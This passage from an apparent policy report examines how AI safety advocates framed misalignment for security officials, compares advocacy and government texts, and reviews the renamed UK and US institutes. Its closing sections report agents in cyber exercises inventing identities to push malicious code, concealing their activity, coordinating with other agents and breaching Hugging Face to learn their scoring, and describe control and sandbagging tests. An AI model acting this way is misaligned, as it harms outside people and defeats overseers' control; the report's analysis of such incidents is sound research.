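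Advocates who respect the officials they brief and come to see them as colleagues more closely resemble the speakers whose memories shifted. A researcher who has described a model's deception as a reliability problem in 20 successful meetings may start to remember it as one. The feedback result suggests that success increases this risk, because an official who understands the briefing and acts on it gives the speaker the same signal as a listener who identifies the right person. Former officials may be especially susceptible because they already belong to the audience's group, though many will have held the institution's view from the start.

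Cohn fits this account only partly. Her distrust of the strategists' judgment should have protected her, but she was trying hard to understand them, which is closer to seeking a shared reality than to earning a reward.

If trust in the listener is what matters, advocates could protect themselves by continuing to explain their work to people who share the original diagnosis. A researcher on a defence contract might present each result to alignment researchers in their terms as well as to the client, and keep the first written account of each experiment to compare with later briefings. On classified work, security rules may prevent the researcher from presenting results to anyone but the client.

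Most people don't spontaneously adapt their arguments to their audience. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to persuade conservatives to accept same-sex marriage, and offered those who succeeded a chance of a $50 bonus. Only 9% appealed to conservative values, while 34% contradicted them. Among conservatives who tried to persuade liberals to support making English the official language, only 8% appealed to liberal values.

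Ignorance was only part of the reason. When other participants saw two finished arguments side by side, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives correctly picked the reframed one as more persuasive to their opponents. Of those who picked it, 20% of the liberals and 6% of the conservatives still said they would not use it. In *Willingness to use moral reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024) found that people support the technique when they think it is effective and oppose it out of concern for integrity.

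Similar concerns could determine which AI safety researchers brief the Pentagon. Those who find the vocabulary dishonest will tend to stay away, so the researchers who do go may care less about restraint from their first day.

### Experiments and careers

Even the longest of these experiments is very short compared with a career. One recycling study found that reframed messages still had an effect after 14 weeks. The megastudy contacted participants again after two weeks, but only 25% replied, too few to show whether the effects had lasted. An official may hear about misalignment dozens of times over several years, from advocates and from contractors with the opposite interest. A survey that tests a message once might miss an effect that appears only with repetition, or find one that fades once somebody argues back.

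The saying-is-believing experiments are just as limited. Students who describe a stranger have no prior opinion of him and no salary, clearance or promotion at stake. A researcher who has worked on misalignment for ten years has a much firmer view, which may be harder to change, but an agency has many more ways to influence an employee than a listener has to influence a student. The effect could therefore be stronger or weaker in an agency than in the laboratory.

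A better study would record researchers' views before they enter government and again some years later. It would need a comparison group, because people also change their minds about AI when the technology changes. Policy fellowships with far more applicants than places could supply one, such as the Federation of American Scientists fellowship that drew 3,700 applicants. Evaluators could compare the last applicants admitted with those who narrowly missed a place. Every year, they could ask both groups what could cause an AI system to deceive its operators and when an agency should refuse to deploy it.

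## What advocates told security audiences and what government documents adopted

From 2024 on, people worried about advanced AI sent Washington several long documents written for national security readers. The government has since published its own plans and laws on the subject. Comparing the two sets shows which of the advocates' ideas reached official texts, though it can't isolate the effect of wording as an experiment could. Useful points of comparison are whether a text names misalignment as a cause of harm, who or what it treats as the threat, and which remedy it recommends.

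### Four texts by advocates

In late 2022 the State Department hired Gladstone AI, a small company that briefs officials on AI, to study the dangers of advanced systems. Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall wrote the company's 2024 report, *Defense in Depth*, drawing on conversations with more than 200 officials, experts and employees of AI companies. They divided the dangers into weaponization, or deliberate misuse, and loss of control to misaligned systems. They called for a new federal agency to license the training of powerful models, a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model, export controls, and money for safety research. The State Department did not endorse the report.

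Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected AI systems to automate AI research within a few years and then quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He named misalignment clearly, writing that controlling such systems was an unsolved technical problem, but he thought researchers could solve it. He most feared that China would steal a model capable of automating AI research. He briefly dismissed a pause, called for much stricter security at AI labs, and expected the government to end up running a national project to build superintelligence.

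*Superintelligence Strategy* was published in March 2025 by the AI safety advocate Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had just won a defence contract. They proposed a counterpart to mutually assured destruction, in which states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. A state would have reason to act if a rival came close, because the rival might become overwhelmingly powerful or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. The argument therefore includes misalignment, but mainly as a reason for one state to attack another's data centres.

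One example is the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which addresses national security practitioners among others. More than 300 people attended the workshops behind it, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, helped pay for it. *Converging Risks* adopts a formula that American intelligence and homeland security agencies already use, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence, and threat equals intent times capability.

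Misalignment fits this formula badly. Suppose an analyst scores every factor from 0 to 1. A foreign intelligence service might get 0.9 for intent and 0.5 for capability, for a threat score of 0.45. A misaligned model that nobody directs has no hostile intent in the usual sense. If the analyst enters 0 for intent, the threat and the risk are both 0, no matter how capable the model is or how bad the consequences would be.

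The Federation of American Scientists partly solves this by allowing that a very advanced system could itself become a threat actor with its own goals, a view it attributes to one of three camps in the AI debate. It also points out that weak oversight, a vulnerability, could produce such a threat, and it warns that the formula is only a heuristic. An official who copies the formula into a slide may omit that warning. The report recommends remedies including better testing, monitoring after deployment, and approval rules that become stricter as the stakes rise. It says that none of this requires halting innovation.

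These are prominent public texts, and advocates may have told officials something different in private briefings.

### The official texts

The White House's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, is mostly about building and adopting AI faster, but one passage recommends investing in interpretability (the ability to explain why a model behaves as it does), control and robustness. The passage explains that developers often can't say why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. The passage also proposes a research programme led by DARPA.

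An alignment researcher would welcome that programme, because the same tools might reveal a model's hidden goal. But the passage presents unpredictability as an obstacle to using AI and does not suggest that training might have given a model goals nobody chose. Most of the dangers the plan discusses directly come from people, such as hackers, makers of biological weapons, thieves, and foreign developers who might hide flaws in their models.

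Congress passed the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 that December. Section 1535, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces in full, requires the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials, chaired by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to plan for AI more advanced than any that exists. The committee must forecast the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), assess what adversaries are doing, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with a public version.

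The committee must also consider how humans could override an AI system, and propose guardrails that keep appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical". Commanders would need an override if a model acted against them, whatever the cause. But the dangers Section 1535 names are misuse of AI and its use by adversaries. The committee could discuss misalignment under several of the section's headings, but none of its assigned tasks require it to.

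Other parts of the act deal with present systems. Section 1533 creates a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles. Section 6601, as Lawfare describes it, requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states.

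Twenty-two days after the act became law, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to make the latest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release and to measure the speed of deployment. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, and created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

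The Center for a New American Security's paper on misalignment quotes the memorandum's remark about "imperfect alignment," which is ambiguous. In an AI strategy, the phrase most naturally refers to models. But the memorandum never defines "alignment," and elsewhere it uses "aligned" for policies that agree with each other, so Hegseth may have meant that offices should act before they had all agreed. If so, the Pentagon's use of the advocates' term is a coincidence. A simple word search would produce similar false matches, because the memorandum also promises "interpretable results" from a project on deterring enemies.

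Hegseth came closer to the misalignment diagnosis in a passage about ideology. He banned models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and ordered that benchmarks for objectivity be a main criterion for buying models. He thus accepted that training can give a model tendencies its user does not want, and that the buyer should test for them. But he blamed developers for putting those tendencies there on purpose.

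Congress was still debating the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act in early December 2026. In June the House Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would create a programme to track and fix AI problems arising from development, testing, purchase or use, as MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports. The bill would also create a framework for deploying models rapidly. The Senate committee's version would set up a department-wide system for using AI agents and allow a separate military command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

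The full House passed its bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* notes that the incident programme survived, while the Senate was deadlocked over Iran and the size of the budget. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to add safety, ethical and legal protections. By then lawmakers' attention was moving to computer chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include three bills restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The negotiators had not yet released the final text.

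### What crossed over

| Text | Is misalignment named as a cause? | Who or what is the threat? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone report, 2024 | Yes, as loss of control | People who weaponize AI, and AI systems | Licences, a ceiling on computing power, export controls, safety research |
| *Situational Awareness*, 2024 | Yes, as an unsolved problem | China above all, then AI systems | Secure labs, a national project, an American lead |
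| *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025 | Yes, as loss of control | Rival states, terrorists, AI systems | Deterrence by sabotage, secure chips and models, economic strength |
| Federation of American Scientists, 2026 | Yes, as one of several views | People and institutions, possibly AI systems | Testing, monitoring, stricter approval for risky uses |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | No, only unexplained behaviour | Malicious people and foreign rivals | Research on interpretability and control, evaluations, faster adoption |
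| Fiscal 2026 act, Section 1535 | No | Misuse and adversaries' AI | Forecasts, guardrails, human override |
| Department of War, 2026 | Doubtful, in one ambiguous phrase | Adversaries and delay | Speed and fewer barriers |
| Fiscal 2027 House bill | No, but its wording allows any cause | Faults and weaknesses in AI systems | Incident reporting, faster deployment |

All four advocacy texts name misalignment, but none of the government texts clearly does. The government still adopted the advocates' proposals for research on interpretability and control, planning for AGI, protection against theft, and human override. It did not adopt licences, a ceiling on computing power, or any rule on when to refuse a model.

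This fits the prediction that a host institution keeps the parts of a message that need no new diagnosis. The fiscal 2026 act offers a fair test of that prediction because Sections 1533 and 6601 both require officials to write documents, which takes little effort. Congress named thieves and saboteurs in Section 6601, but in Section 1533 it asked for testing procedures in general terms. The team could include a test for deception, though the Congressional Research Service's summary mentions no requirement to do so.

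Advocates' calls for restraint had already weakened. The Gladstone report asked for binding limits on what developers may train, but Aschenbrenner rejected a pause, and Hendrycks and his co-authors relied on the threat of sabotage to slow AI development. Four texts by different people are too few to establish a trend, but the government was not solely responsible for dropping restraint, because some advocates had already left it out.

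The broad wording of the House incident programme may matter more than a mention of misalignment would. If a model misleads its operators because of its training, an official could report this as a problem arising from development without identifying an enemy or settling a dispute about the model's goals.

### Whether the advocates caused it

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it helped Section 1533 survive negotiations between the House and the Senate. This is plausible, since negotiators drop many provisions and a persistent lobbyist can save one. But it is the group's own account, and a list of wins leaves out the provisions the group supported and lost. Even if ARI did help the section survive, that would not show that it supplied the idea.

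The vocabulary of Section 1535 suggests that advocates had some influence. A likely forerunner, the U.S. Senate's *119 S2604 IS* (2025), would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The final act kept AGI in the committee's duties but replaced it in the name with the vaguer "Artificial Intelligence Futures". The term AGI came from AI researchers, not defence officials. But by 2025 AI companies routinely used it in their publicity, so Congress could have picked it up from them instead.

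The government had its own reasons for most of the other elements, and often earlier ones. DARPA began funding research on explainable AI in 2017. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles already required that people be able to switch off systems that show unintended behaviour, which is close to the override in Section 1535. Its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons contained the phrase "loss of control", but the phrase referred to an unauthorized person taking control of the weapon.

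The chip restrictions come closest to a natural experiment. Advocates had asked for export controls for years. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove one such measure from the defence act. In November 2026 a scandal linked Nvidia's chief executive to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scandal fuelled a push by both parties to add controls to the next defence act. The advocates' arguments had changed little, but there was now an alleged spy, a kind of danger Congress already understood. However, the three bills had been in preparation for months, and Democrats had just won both chambers in the midterm elections.

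Advocates therefore probably helped keep some provisions from being dropped and put AGI on the Pentagon's agenda. There is little evidence that lawmakers or the Pentagon adopted their view of the problem. Drafts of the bills and interviews with congressional staff could provide more evidence.

### The case for speaking the language of security

Advocates disagree about whether any of this was wise. Those in favour argue mainly that it was politically necessary. Republicans controlled Washington in 2025 and had little interest in regulating a commercial technology, but they might agree to make a strategic military asset safe and reliable. Some advocates also feared that leading Republicans had come to associate "AI safety" with progressive politics, and thought national security officials were among the few who could persuade the party otherwise.

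The fiscal 2026 act supports them to some extent, since a Republican Congress used it to order the Pentagon to assess its models and plan for AGI. In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, counts the committee and the assessment framework among the act's most important provisions for AI oversight. A broader civilian bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still in the House in November 2026. Its Democratic sponsor was rewriting it and might have to proceed without her Republican co-author.

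The strongest evidence against the security route is Hegseth's treatment of testing as a blocker. Congress had told the department to assess its models, but within weeks of the act the department was looking for rules to waive. A defender of the security route could reply that this is why a statute is worth having, because the Barrier Removal Board can't waive one. A statute does protect the duty to create a framework, but it gives less protection to the tests themselves, because the department will write them and the board might then treat them as waivable policy.

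Khlaaf and West's charge that such advocacy speeds up military adoption also remains. The Democratic victories weaken the argument from necessity, at least in Congress, although the same president still runs the Pentagon. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, so lawmakers were evidently willing to use the word "safety" again. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to respond when AI systems "malfunction or are compromised", a phrase that again omits misalignment.

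### Whether predictions of securitization come true by themselves

In Merton's classic example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a sound bank fails because its customers hear that it is failing and withdraw their money. Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* makes a similar argument about AI. He uses "securitisation" more loosely than Buzan and his co-authors, to mean any movement of AI, or of decisions about it, from civilian and commercial hands into national security. He places aircraft carriers at one end of a spectrum of securitisation, the internet near the other, and energy production in between.

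Leicht argues that several groups gain by predicting this movement. Leading AI companies could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors. Defence contractors want investors to expect more contracts. Safety advocates want a message that Republicans will accept, and some people talk about securitization simply to convey how powerful AI will become. Others then adapt their proposals to these predictions. Money, staff and draft policies follow until security agencies really are in charge, without any debate about whether they should be.

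Leicht, writing soon after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, saw little sign that the change was inevitable. Defence contracts for AI were a tiny part of the Pentagon's budget. President Trump had presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing, almost entirely as a civilian project. Commercial sales and venture capital were paying for progress that the government would otherwise have to fund, and Trump's allies in the technology industry opposed government control.

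Events have since moved partly in the direction he feared. The Pentagon put commercial models on its classified networks and called for an "AI-first" force. Yet Hegseth's 30-day rule depends on companies continuing to release models to the public on their own schedule. In September 2026 the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" and announced an accord with industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The government still looked more like a very large customer than an owner on Leicht's spectrum.

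Leicht lists several drawbacks of taking securitization further. Officials could dismiss outside experts by pointing to secret information, and could remove decisions from public view. Military competition would encourage everyone to cut corners on safety. Unequal access to AI could itself cause conflict. The commercial system that had put the United States ahead might suffer. He also calls securitization irreversible, which seems too strong, since Hegseth removed climate change from the Pentagon's plans within months. At least the vocabulary can be reversed. Leicht is more convincing about classified knowledge, defence contracts and budgets, which give people a lasting interest in keeping things as they are.

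The best reply to Leicht is that Merton's bank was sound until people believed otherwise, but AI's military value doesn't depend on what people predict. A model that can find flaws in an enemy's software is useful to an army either way, and Leicht grants that military relevance may be higher than he thinks. Asking for a better test in a contract is also very different from predicting that generals will take over the labs, so his argument applies much better to *Situational Awareness* than to a technical paper on assurance.

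The civilian bills give his side some support. The redrafted FRONTIER Act would require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. That danger doesn't depend on a foreign adversary, and the bill addresses it more directly than any of the defence texts does. But the sponsor had not yet secured her Republican colleague's agreement, so the bill may also show why others chose to frame the issue as national security.

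### A national frame and a human one

Critics within the AI safety community make a different objection to Aschenbrenner. They accept that superintelligence might threaten survival, but ask whose survival comes first. By one critic's count, *Situational Awareness* mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. Getting ahead of China is the natural response if the goal is to protect the nation, but if the goal is to protect humanity, the danger is the technology itself and it makes sense for rivals to restrain each other.

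The critics rely on Nathan Sears, a political scientist who studied macrosecuritization, the scholarly term for attempts to present a danger as a threat to all of humanity. His 2023 study covers ten attempts, including those on nuclear and biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI, and examines three in particular depth. He found that they usually failed when the great powers treated the danger as a matter of national survival. For instance, after 1945 many scientists wanted an international body to control atomic energy. The United States proposed one in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but the Americans and Soviets did not trust each other enough to give up the bomb, and an arms race followed. Attempts to deal with the ozone hole, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded at least partly.

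Aschenbrenner's best answer is that a country one or two years ahead could spend an extra six months on alignment at the critical moment and keep its lead, while a country two months ahead could not. Lab security helps too, because a pause achieves little if a rival can steal the model and continue. Someone who cares only about misalignment could accept both points.

The critics reply that a government that has for years treated its lead as necessary for national survival will be reluctant to give any of it up. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had no bomb within reach, and in the late 1950s American politicians campaigned on a nonexistent "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Aschenbrenner's plan requires officials to believe completely in the race and then stop believing in it at the right moment. This objection seems stronger than the one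 based on word counts, since it would apply even if he had referred to "humanity" throughout.

Sears's evidence is partly circular, a weakness Benford would recognize. Sears's definition of a failed macrosecuritization includes the failure of states to respond adequately, so part of the link between failed macrosecuritization and inadequate response is true by definition. The cases still show that national rivalry often accompanied failure, but they can't easily show that the national frame caused it, because distrust leads rivals both to speak of national survival and to refuse to cooperate.

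Strategic arguments about each side's own survival helped produce the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which is evidence that the two frames can coexist. *Superintelligence Strategy* tries something similar by giving each state a selfish reason to fear anyone's superintelligence. Governments would find it easier to defend cooperation at home on those grounds than by appealing to humanity. But two governments that plan to sabotage each other's data centres may find it hard to share alignment research.

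### Nuclear analogies

Most of these texts draw on nuclear history. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites both examples and argues that such comparisons are misdirecting policy. People who want international rules also make nuclear comparisons when they propose inspectors for AI like those who monitor nuclear programmes.

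She stresses a difference in how the technology reaches people. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the harm follows directly and quickly. When the head of an AI company decides to release a model, millions of people may use and improve it, and the harm depends on what some of them do. Rules designed for a few guarded warheads may therefore be of little help with models that anyone can use.

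Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of letting one person make enormous decisions. Members of Congress have tried to limit the president's sole authority over the first use of nuclear weapons, and she sees similar concern about the heads of AI companies.

The harms she describes here come mostly from malicious users. The nuclear analogy has a further problem when applied to misalignment, because a warhead has no goals and does not behave differently during an inspection. Mutually assured destruction also relies on each side being able to see an attack and retaliate. *Superintelligence Strategy* would instead require a state to strike before its rival finished its AI project, so the state would need to know how close the rival was. Satellites that can count missile silos can't show what a model in a data centre has learned to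 do.

Advocates who use the nuclear analogy can answer that it reminds officials of something they have already accepted, that a technology can be too dangerous to leave to competition. The analogy also extends to nuclear accidents, which are less familiar than the Manhattan Project but more like misalignment. *Converging Risks* cites Charles Perrow and Scott Sagan's work on accidents in complex systems, including the American nuclear arsenal. They argued that small faults in such systems can combine in unforeseen ways and spread faster than operators can react, even when everyone involved is competent and no enemy has acted. An officer who knows how often false alarms and lost bombs endangered the country that owned the weapons is already familiar with part of the argument about misalignment, that a technology can endanger its owner without an enemy's involvement.

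## What institutions did: renamed institutes and the 2026 incidents

Researchers in a government agency can study misalignment even when the laws and strategies that govern the agency never mention it. Two institutes, one British and one American, dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Both have published some of their work, so it is possible to check whether their researchers do this. The events of 2026 were a harder test. AI agents that no hostile state had sent broke into outside systems, so security officials had to respond to roughly the danger that advocates had described.

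### The British institute and its new name

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four subjects for the institute's early evaluations: whether models could help malicious people, whether they harmed society (for instance through biased outputs), how well their safeguards held, and whether people might lose control of them. Loss of control covered a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself, or adapt when people tried to intervene, none of which requires an adversary. The paper put both safety and security in scope, so the institute had a security remit well before "security" was added to its name.

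In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, announced at a security conference in Munich that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of serious risks, all of which involve people misusing AI. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The press release does not mention loss of control, though it quotes Kyle promising that the institute's work "won't change".

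Kyle's other accounts did not quite agree with this one. He told the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", although the government had listed bias among the team's subjects in 2023. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) made a point the press release had left out: risks might come not only from people who misuse models but "from the models themselves", and the country must not ignore them. Other programmes in his department would deal with bias.

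Critics noticed the institute's narrower scope at once. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes one who was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from it. The AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, took the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI.

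The institute's research agenda, which techUK (2025) described that May, shows how much of the 2023 remit survived.

| Subject | Remit, 2023 | Renaming, February 2025 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | The leading examples | Two risk areas |
| Crime such as fraud | Cybercrime only | New team | A risk area |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Dropped | Not a research area |
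| Other effects on society | Included | Not mentioned | Two risk areas, on social resilience and on manipulation of people |
| Loss of control | Included | Only in Kyle's letter | A risk area, with separate teams on control and alignment |

### What the British institute worked on

In the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, the control team assumes that current alignment methods can't guarantee that an AI system's goals match what people intend. This assumption describes misalignment without mentioning an adversary. The institute's alignment team warns more bluntly in *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, a post for other researchers, that no known technical remedy is reliable for systems beyond AGI.

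The planned experiments match these statements. One group of tests concerns sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can or would do during testing. A model might underperform whenever it recognizes a test, or wait to misbehave until a date when testing should be over. It might also misbehave so rarely that a small test misses it. If it misbehaved in one task in 10,000, the 3,000 trials in the earlier procurement example would have about a 74% chance of finding nothing, even if the model recognized none of them as tests.

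The control team also built copies of the computer systems inside an AI company. Researchers give a model an ordinary job in these copies and a hidden task, such as stealing the model's weights or sabotaging safety research, and check whether the monitoring catches it. The institute maps the dangers using fault tree analysis, a method from industries such as nuclear power. Engineers start with an unacceptable outcome and work backwards through the failures that could combine to cause it. This partly answers Khlaaf and West's complaint that alignment researchers ignore established safety engineering, though the agenda sets no threshold of acceptable risk.

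The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported in February 2026 that the institute's Alignment Project had more than £27 million for some 60 research projects, or about £450,000 each. The total included £5.6 million from OpenAI, which makes the project partly dependent on a company whose models the institute tests.

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* requires applicants to address how to stop AI systems from threatening "our collective security", even when the systems may try to do so. The phrase would be familiar to a defence official, but the question makes sense only to someone who accepts that AI systems themselves could be a threat. This is probably the closest that official wording from 2025 and 2026 came to successful frame bridging.

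But the commitment wavered. In March 2026 the institute expected to take new applications that summer. By August, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it planned other academic grants.

In *Our 2025 year in review*, the AI Security Institute's director, Beaumont (2025), praised its "more focused remit" and reported tests of more than 30 advanced models, including work on self-replication and sandbagging. By July 2026 the institute had over 100 technical staff. It did not publish how many worked on alignment or control, so outsiders cannot tell whether their share grew or shrank.

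The record shows that the institute narrowed its work on bias, but the renaming looks more like decoupling for misalignment, since that work continued under the new name. But the institute published its agenda within three months of the renaming, so most of the people who wrote it had joined when it was still an institute for safety. People who join an institute for security may choose a different agenda, and it is too early to know whether they will.

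### The American institute and its consortium

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In 2024 it signed agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that November it formed a task force with the Defense Department and other agencies to study AI's risks to national security. Like its British counterpart, it had taken on security work before it was renamed.

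In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his announcement, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He said CAISI would make voluntary agreements with companies, test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and examine foreign AI systems for back doors and malign influence. He did not list loss of control among the dangers.

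CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, published that September, followed the new remit closely. CAISI reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The risk it described involved a model made by a foreign rival and exploited by an attacker.

In January 2026 CAISI asked the public for information about the security of AI agents. Its notice covered hijacking and back doors, and also models that nobody had compromised but that might exploit flaws in their instructions or pursue misaligned objectives. It described such models in ordinary computer-security terms, as a possible threat to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. The misalignment diagnosis therefore still appeared in an American security document, though at the end of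 a list of attacks. A request for information takes little commitment, however, and tests that CAISI ran as a result would be stronger evidence that the diagnosis had influenced its work.

The original institute had also formed a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST's new instructions to consortium members no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". NIST reportedly renamed the consortium in May 2026, more than a year after the instructions changed, so the new name can't have caused that change. It is impossible to tell whether members changed their research or only how they described it without comparing their experiments from before and after the new instructions.

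The American institute's remit clearly narrowed. Comparing American models with Chinese ones could plausibly have displaced other work, because it gives a small staff plenty to do, but too little has been published to establish that it did.

### What the change of name explains

The two governments changed their vocabulary in similar ways within four months of each other, but with different results. Funding is one likely reason for the difference. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British institute's annual budget at about £66 million and the American agency's at $10 million. Even a director who cared a great deal about misalignment would struggle to staff control and alignment teams on the American budget while also evaluating foreign models.

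Elections also affected the institutes. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, so by June 2025 the American institute had lost some of its political support. Britain had also changed its governing party, but Labour kept the institute. Its renaming may have been aimed partly at Washington, since three days before Kyle announced it, Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. If the government did want to please the Americans, the new name may have protected the institute's existing work.

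That protection did not stop Trump from asking OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold their latest models from British testers until American labs had tested them, as TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports. The British government negotiated with the White House and regained access. Even with "security" in its name, an institute that tests unreleased models depends on the companies that own them and on any government those companies want to please.

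### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In December 2025 the British institute's models had shown no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in its tests, Greenberg reported for the technology site Digit. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* traces the data to a routine exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network. The institute had run the exercise 122 times using seven models, with open internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

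In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

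Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs in which an agent exceeded its task. It took part in 43 runs, so its rate was about 21%. This rate does not reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere, because the runs were not independent (some agents built on what earlier ones had left) and most of the 19 actions belonged to one line of activity.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to solve the exercise, and deceiving a stranger was one way to do that. The institute's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also went outside their task in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The institute can't yet say when the agent understood that the people were real. Testers had the same difficulty with Astra.

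A sceptic could reasonably call this a configuration accident, in which someone left internet access open and an agent assigned to carry out attacks attacked the wrong targets. That explains the missing network controls better than it explains the false identities. Most of the incident counts as misalignment if the term covers an agent's means as well as its final goal. None of this is evidence of a lasting hidden aim.

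The institute's remedies come mostly from security, such as narrower internet access and monitoring during tests. But it directed them at the model, and concluded that containment should not depend on a model respecting its limits. It published the finding instead of classifying it. It is also studying the incident as an alignment problem and plans an outside review by METR, which evaluates AI models.

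A larger incident had already taken place in July, when agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that OpenAI's models reached the production database. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to TechRadar, and Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed incidents of their own.

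### How British officials responded

We can compare what the same government said before and after these incidents. In April 2026 the UK security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced a "national cyber shield". Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* reports that in his speech he spoke of the dangers of advanced AI but identified the attackers as hostile states, including Russia, Iran and China.

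In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told AI companies to listen when their scientists warned of danger, and not to release systems whose risks they could not control. The government would also consider extending a cyber security bill to cover cases where autonomous systems evade human oversight, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers. Even incident reporting might apply only to the hospitals and utilities that suffer an attack.

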